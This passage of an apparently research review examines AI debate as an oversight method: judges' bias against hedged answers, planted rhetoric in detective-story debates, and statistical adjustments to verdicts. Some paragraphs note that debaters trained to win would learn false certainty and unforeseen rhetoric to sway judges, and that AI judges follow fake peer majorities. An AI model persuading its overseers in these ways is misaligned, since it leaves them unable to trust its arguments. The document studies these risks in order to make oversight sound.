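| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 89.4 | 52.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 88.4 | 63.4 | 58.0 |
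| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 93.5 | 75.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 93.1 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 94.8 | 90.3 | 88.3 |

Because of the same preference, Llama 3 8B scored 25 points lower when the right answer was hedged and 12 points higher when the wrong answer was hedged. The stronger judges were much less affected.

The last two columns also show that emphatic certainty did not help the wrong answer. For every judge, a hedged right answer did better against an emphatic wrong answer than against a plain one, so these judges were penalising doubt rather than rewarding certainty. Because Yin and colleagues always changed both answers together, their results cannot show which change caused the errors, and "confidence bias" may be a misleading name for what they measured.

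Lee and colleagues also tried two remedies on Llama 3 70B. In one, they warned the judge that "the epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving" (epistemic markers are expressions of certainty or doubt). In the other, they asked it to reason step by step before deciding.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | No remedy | Warning | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Confident | 75.8 | 78.9 | 90.5 |
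| Confident | Hedged | 93.5 | 91.9 | 95.9 |
| Confident | Confident | 86.8 | 87.4 | 94.9 |
| Hedged | Hedged | 87.2 | 87.1 | 94.7 |
| Average | | 85.8 | 86.3 | 94.0 |

The warning appears to raise the judge's accuracy by 3.1 points on the one-sided test, but by only 0.5 points over all four combinations, because the warned judge did worse when the right answer was the confident one. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from shifting errors from one kind of pair to another. The warned judge did not over-correct, since it still did 13 points better when the right answer was confident than when it was hedged.

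Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on all four combinations, by 7 to 8 points where the styles matched. It made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which reduced the influence of wording. The second pass that Yin and colleagues tested also involves reasoning, so it may work the same way. Newer judges may respond differently to warnings. A mirrored version of the 500 pairs would settle both questions.

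### Human readers and confident text

People can also miss errors in confident text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write in a cautious or an assertive tone, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers checked a subset of the texts to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the percentage of texts marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

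| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. However, the instruction changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it, so this was not a controlled test of style. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew the purpose of the study and checked only part of the material the crowdworkers saw.

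Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the content more closely. They took AI-written explanations of moral judgments about pictured scenes and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in many of them. They then randomly assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely". Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no clear effect on whether they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

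These percentages appear to include explanations without a planted error, so some of the difference may come from false alarms. Hedged wording may make readers suspicious of sound explanations as well as flawed ones. They would then report more errors without being better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

Lee and colleagues found no such effect in people. Nine participants, three for each kind of wording, marked 100 short answers as correct or incorrect. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But these participants had the correct answers to compare against. The crowdworkers had to look up the facts themselves, which is closer to judging a debate on an unfamiliar subject.

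AI judges accepted fewer correct answers when those answers expressed doubt, even with the correct answer available to them. In the same kind of marking task, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers, but only 73.7% after the researchers added phrases of doubt. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%.

### When doubt is evidence

Expressions of certainty or doubt can change what an answer claims, but these tests treat them as style, which a good judge should ignore. "It is possible that nails stop growing after death" would be reasonable to say even if they did not stop. "It is an indisputable fact that nails grow" adds the false claim that nobody disputes it. EMBER's phrases of doubt include "I don't know" and "seems unlikely", and the second can turn an answer into a denial.

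One way to treat confidence as content is to read it as a probability, such as 60% for a hedged answer and 99% for a confident one. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts in which lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the answer is true, or 0 if it is false.

| | Hedged (60%) | Confident (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong answer | 0.36 | 0.98 |

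A hedged right answer should still beat a confident wrong one, as Yin and colleagues assume. But confidence makes a right answer better and a wrong answer worse. A style adjustment that subtracts the same amount for confidence from every answer cannot account for both effects.

A speaker's doubt can also be evidence about whether an answer is right. A well-calibrated speaker is right 60% of the time when 60% sure, so a judge who cannot check the facts should give that speaker's hedges some weight. How much weight depends on how reliably the speaker's wording indicates accuracy. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the confidence phrases AI models write are an unreliable guide to their accuracy.

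Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often five open-weight models hedged without being asked to. The models answered 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and one missing a key detail. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But the models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, and in 11.1% of their right ones.

These rates give a rough idea of what a hedge is worth to a judge comparing a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that each answer contains a hedge at the measured rate, independently of the other:

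- only the wrong answer is hedged in 0.247 × 0.889 = 22.0% of pairs
- only the right answer is hedged in 0.111 × 0.753 = 8.4% of pairs

When exactly one answer is hedged, the unhedged one is right 72% of the time (22.0/30.3), so a judge with no other information should pick it. In the other 70% of pairs, both answers or neither are hedged and this judge would have to guess, so its overall accuracy would be only 57%. Hedges may be even less informative than this suggests, because models may hedge more on hard questions, where either answer is likely to contain a hedge.

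On the confidence set, a judge that used this evidence would be wrong every time, because Yin and colleagues hedged the right answers. A judge therefore loses marks on their test for a habit that would help it slightly on ordinary answers. As on RM-Bench, whether a remedy helps depends on the mix of cases. In EMBER, the warning raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.1% when only the right answer was hedged, and lowered it from 95.5% to 94.6% when only the wrong one was. If only the right answer is hedged in 28% of pairs and only the wrong one in the other 72%, accuracy is 88.9% with or without the warning.

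Hedges help a judge more when they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI system's messages about moves in a puzzle. Hedged messages lowered their average rating of the moves' correctness from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100, but helped them tell right moves from wrong ones. An exploratory group, for which an uncertainty threshold determined when the system hedged, showed no similar benefit. That group accepted 60.1% of the correct moves, while people who saw generic messages accepted 79.0%.

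If judges penalise doubt, a debater rewarded for winning has little reason to hedge. An honest debater who admits uncertainty loses debates it should win, so training would teach it to sound certain. Once both sides always sound certain, their wording no longer helps the judge, and there is no difference between them for a warning about confidence to correct.

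## Detective debates with planted rhetoric and a known culprit

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from judges comparing separate answers. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge full debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. The researchers planted rhetoric in the debates, sometimes on the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes on the side accusing an innocent suspect. The rhetoric moved verdicts towards whichever side used it, by 8.6 percentage points on average, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Although the study made no style adjustment, its data show what an adjustment to debate verdicts would require.

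### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The stories concern a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. Each has a published solution, which serves as the ground truth. One AI debater accuses the culprit, and the other accuses the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Each side describes the scene, makes its accusation and then rebuts the other's, so a debate has six turns. Participants read the debate but not the story, and earned a $0.50 bonus for picking the right side.

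In the necklace story, the thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet. The rival suspect is Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with large pockets and also went near the bedroom where the necklace was.

Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- *anchoring*, which makes one early reason the reference point and keeps returning to it
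- *fallacies*, such as a sweeping conclusion from a single incident
- *jargon*, which describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms
- *verbosity*, which makes the case longer

Each of the four stories has one plain debate and two versions of every combination of rhetoric and side. With four kinds of rhetoric and two sides, that makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each kind of rhetoric therefore appears equally often on both sides, unlike in the test by Yin and colleagues, where only wrong answers sounded confident.

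### A predictor with a sign

Call the side that speaks first A and the other B. Let X be +1 if A uses the planted rhetoric, −1 if B does and 0 in a plain debate. The regression is

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

The constant α describes how often people choose A when neither side uses the rhetoric, and a positive β means the rhetoric attracts votes to the side using it. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366.

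| Debate | People | Chose A | Predicted by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Rhetoric on side A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Rhetoric on side B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

Moving the rhetoric from B to A raises A's predicted share from 52.0% to 69.3%. Half of that difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the side with the rhetoric (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

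The regression assumes that rhetoric helps both sides equally, compared with a plain debate, but the observed shares don't fit this very well. Rhetoric on side B cut A's share by 21 points, while rhetoric on side A did not raise it. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the mismatch may be due to chance (a test of fit on these counts gives p ≈ 0.06). The difference between the two conditions with rhetoric is well supported, but how each compares with a plain debate is less certain.

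None of the four kinds of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect by itself.

| Rhetoric | Shift towards its side (points) | 95% interval | p-value | p-value corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 | 0.209 |

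Each estimate depends on only 72 to 76 people who saw that kind of rhetoric. All four are in the same direction, and a test for differences among them found none (p = 0.956). These data cannot provide a usable separate coefficient for length or for jargon.

### Why average accuracy hardly moved

The published counts imply the following accuracy in each condition.

| Side with the rhetoric | Accuracy |
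|---|---|
| Neither | 51.4% |
| The side accusing the culprit | about 60% |
| The side accusing the innocent suspect | about 43% |
| Both manipulated conditions together | 51.5% |

Suppose people are right with probability p in plain debates, and rhetoric adds d to a side's chance of winning. Accuracy is then p + d when the true side uses it and p − d when the false side does. If each happens equally often, the average is p, however large d is. Comparing only the 51.4% with the 51.5% would therefore suggest that the rhetoric was harmless. The signed predictor avoids this because it records which side had the rhetoric, so the two effects don't cancel.

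By the same arithmetic, even an adjustment that perfectly restored the verdicts people would have given in plain debates would not improve overall accuracy on this study's mix of debates. It would raise accuracy by about eight points where only the false side used rhetoric, but lower it by about nine where only the true side did.

Recognising the rhetoric had a similar result. After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). Rejecting the manipulated side leads to the wrong verdict when that side is right. The 48% is also hard to interpret, because people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

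### Changes besides style

The effect of verbosity, the largest of the four, is a poor estimate of the influence of length because the longer version of an argument also includes a second reason for suspicion, with its own facts. In one necklace debate where the case against the colonel was made more verbose, a participant chose that side because the colonel's large pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet. The story's outline lists the pockets as the additional reason to suspect him, which is the kind of material that the verbose version adds. This participant may have been persuaded by the extra evidence, weak as it was, rather than by length.

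Fallacies change the reasoning, so a judge who falls for one has misjudged the content. Jargon comes closest to pure style, since it is meant to add no evidence or reasoning. Its estimated effect is 7.2 points, but the true effect could easily be zero.

The opponent also had no chance to point out a straw man, translate the jargon or answer the extra reason. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's turns, so the opposing rebuttal still answered the original accusation. This makes it easier to isolate the rhetoric's effect, but it removes the safeguard that debate is supposed to provide. In a live debate the effect might be smaller, or larger if the opponent wasted its turn complaining about style.

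Selection probably enlarged the effect as well. Six AI models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if at least one model switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. In the debates they kept, these models picked the culprit in 78% of verdicts when the true side had the rhetoric and 28% when the false side did. Half of that difference is 25 points, about three times the 8.6-point shift among people, but it is inflated because the same verdicts decided which debates to keep. The shift among people was measured only with rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, so ordinary rhetoric would probably move people less. Repeated attempts may also have favoured versions that happened to argue better, and an analyst would not want to adjust away the effect of better arguments.

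With only four stories, the effects of the debate format are hard to separate from the peculiarities of each case. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an advantage for the first speaker. But the culprit's accuser always went first in the quarterback and necklace debates and always second in the other two, so the quarterback and necklace mysteries may just have been easier. In the plain debates, people chose the first speaker in 51 of 72 verdicts, while the AI models did so in 9 of 24, which hints that the advantage is real. Running each debate in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

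The interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points comes from resampling participants, so it covers uncertainty from the choice of participants but not from the choice of stories.

### Adjusting a panel's vote

An adjustment subtracts a style term from a margin, but one person's verdict is only a name, such as "Fiona" or "the colonel", and has no margin. A panel's margin can be calculated from its votes. If a share v of its members choose a side, the margin for that side is ln(v/(1 − v)).

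The study neither formed panels nor adjusted any votes, so this calculation is only an illustration. A shift of 8.6 points from an even split gives a share of 58.6%, which in log-odds is ln(0.586/0.414), or about 0.35. If a panel votes 58% to 42% for the side that used rhetoric, that side's log-odds are about 0.32. Subtracting 0.35 leaves −0.03, a share of just over 49%, so the other side wins.

The uncertainty in the estimate is large enough to change the verdict. At the lower end of the interval, 2.9 points, the term is 0.12 and the adjusted share is 55%, so the verdict stands. At the upper end, 14.2 points, the term is 0.58 and the share falls to 43.5%. The panel's vote also has sampling error. With 100 members, a vote of 58% has a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 68%, and a panel of twelve can produce 58% with seven votes.

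An analyst would also have to know which side used the rhetoric. Only 30% of participants in manipulated debates identified it, and 49% of those who read a plain debate reported some bias in it. A program can count words, but recognising a fallacy or an irrelevant anchor requires judging the content. If both sides use rhetoric, X is zero, so the adjustment subtracts nothing.

The votes must also be independent. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges saw randomly generated verdicts presented as their peers'. In 410 of the 458 cases where a judge changed its verdict, it moved towards the random majority. If a panel talks before voting, a slight preference for one side can become an overwhelming majority, and a fixed term of 0.35 would then be far too small.

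Panels can be useful for other reasons. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it, while no method of combining votes significantly helped groups of AI judges. Highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable in their study, but in the detective debates, people who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, so giving their votes extra weight would not have helped.

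Whether the adjustment makes a large panel more accurate depends on the close debates. Let q be the share of the panel that would vote for the true side in a plain debate. A term of 0.35 can change the outcome only if q is between about 41% and 59%. The adjustment corrects verdicts that the false side won through rhetoric when q is between 50% and 59%, but it overturns correct verdicts that the true side won through rhetoric when q is between 41% and 50%. If both sides use rhetoric equally often, accuracy rises only if q is above 50% in more of the close debates than it is below 50%.

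Adjusting for rhetoric would leave many errors uncorrected. Among participants who explained their choice, only 29% were right about the missing briefcase. Even if the innocent suspect's side had used the rhetoric every time, adding 0.35 to the log-odds for the culprit would raise that share to just 37%. Better evidence, or more attention to it, might help more. In the necklace debates, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence such as the heel marks were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who cited something else. But in the quarterback story, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse.

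### Where debate experiments get their answer keys

Checking an adjustment requires debates with known answers, but debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone. Researchers have therefore found several ways to give the experimenter knowledge that the judge lacks.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue about a question on a science-fiction story that the models could read and the judge could not. A program marked which of the models' quotations appeared in the story. People who had read the story supplied the correct answer, and the researchers kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly when given unlimited time.

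Fact-checking is another source of labels. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They selected claims partly for the absence of stylistic "tells" that would give away whether a claim was true. They recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views of the pandemic.

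Elasky and colleagues use computer-marked problems and puzzles that are often too hard for the weaker judge. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved 12.5% of the puzzles and judged the work of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. They report macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores for recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly even if most of the answers are right.

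The table compares debate against both no assistance and one-sided advice, in which a single model argues for an answer. The Elasky figures are macro-F1 scores for one judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on programming problems. In that row, "no assistance" means the judge sees the proposed answer without any further argument.

| Study | Judges | No assistance | One-sided advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
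| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people scored 78.5% on the COVID-19 claims, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona. The rows are not comparable because the questions, judges and available help all differ.

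Two of these studies come close to testing a style adjustment. Khan and colleagues had debaters submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. Measured against known answers, AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so the prose around the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. Removing that prose is a drastic way to remove rhetoric, and it also removes explanation. Like a word limit, it is applied before the verdict, and it works only when there is a text to quote.

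In the other test, Elasky and colleagues removed four instructions warning the judge about advocacy, including those to treat the proposer's defence of its answer as biased and to verify the answer independently. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 for one-sided advice, and from 0.83 to 0.85 for debates, a change within the margin of error. In the transcripts they examined, the sceptical judge had often invented counterexamples to correct answers. The test shows that a judge told to be suspicious can become less accurate. It doesn't show what a warning about style would do, because the four instructions were removed together and were about advocacy.

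In the hidden-story debates, when Khan and colleagues selected each debater's most persuasive arguments, this helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, and judges became more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) similarly reports that judges' accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debaters were trained to win. An adjustment that removed everything persuasive about these arguments would probably over-correct.

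The probability an AI judge assigns to each side can serve as the margin without a panel, but a coefficient estimated from people would be of little use for AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident and sometimes gave a side more than 98% even though swapping the two answers reversed its verdict. A probability of 98% is a margin of 3.9 in log-odds, and subtracting 0.35 from that margin would lower the probability only to 97%.

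### Arguments of 30 to 300 words

Most debate experiments control length with a limit. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured debaters with higher word limits, so they asked for about 100 words per argument and rejected anything over 150. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) varied the limit in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. One model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms, another argued forcefully for a false one, and neither could reply to the other. Both had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 in steps of 30. The judge was the same kind of model.

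Their measure counts confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. It divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all its verdicts. Suppose a judge gives four verdicts with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first and last are wrong. It is wrong half the time, but its weighted error rate is (0.9 + 0.3)/2.6 = 46%, because one of its errors was hesitant.

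For most of the five small open models, the weighted rate was lowest at limits of about 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, Mistral 7B's confident errors increased again, while Phi-4 stayed fairly steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out details the judge needs and very long ones allow more emotive language.

This evidence can help set a word limit, but it doesn't show how to adjust a verdict. Both sides had the same limit, so their arguments usually differed little in length, and a correction based on that difference would have subtracted little at any setting. The persuasive side was also always wrong, so the test is one-sided in the same way as Yin and colleagues' test. The best length may also apply only to short factual questions.

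### Questions without an answer key

Literature searches found no study that applies a style adjustment to debate verdicts and scores the results against known answers. In a related paper, *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), AI models ranked the arguments in online debates. With plain instructions, they did worse on long arguments than on short ones. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made their performance more even. But the models were scored against a ranking that a formal method calculated from the structure of each debate. This ranking measures how well arguments stand up to one another, so a well-defended falsehood can rank highly.

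Researchers can measure part of what an adjustment needs without knowing the correct answers. The 8.6-point estimate uses only which side had the rhetoric and which side people chose, not the solutions to the mysteries. Researchers could plant rhetoric in debates about economic policy or research plans in the same way and estimate how much it sways judges.

These debates could not show how often the side with the rhetoric is right, which determines whether removing its influence helps. Existing experiments differ on this, largely because of their design. Liu and colleagues gave rhetoric to the true and false sides equally often, while Agarwal and Khanna gave it only to the false side. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the more persuasive arguments favoured the truth, but a program verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a debater could invent a version of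 the story in which its answer is correct. These experiments do not show what happens when experts argue about a question that nobody can settle.

Questions with answer keys are also unusual in having one clearly right answer and, usually, evidence compact enough to quote, cite or run as a test. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their results extend to work that is harder to check. This is reasonable, since a critic can point out a hidden assumption in a research proposal much as it can point out a bug. However, a judge can work through a counterexample and see a program fail, but often has no equivalent check on a claim about what an experiment would show. Presentation may have more influence when claims are hard to check, and longer arguments may be more necessary.

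A direct test on labelled debates would need a large sample. If an adjustment reverses one panel verdict in ten, and 60% of the reversals correct a wrong verdict, the expected result of McNemar's test reaches the usual threshold for significance at 96 reversals, which takes 960 debates. With 25 people on each panel, that is 24,000 verdicts, 65 times as many as Liu and colleagues collected. AI judges would make the test much cheaper, but it would then validate the adjustment only for AI judges.

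Such a test could also measure how well an adjustment transfers to other kinds of debate. Researchers could, for example, estimate the coefficient on the mysteries and apply it unchanged to debates about fact-checked claims and then about programming problems. If the coefficient didn't transfer between these questions, which have known answers, it would be a poor choice for questions without known answers. Success would be encouraging, but debaters trained against the adjusted judge could still learn forms of rhetoric that none of the test debates contained.
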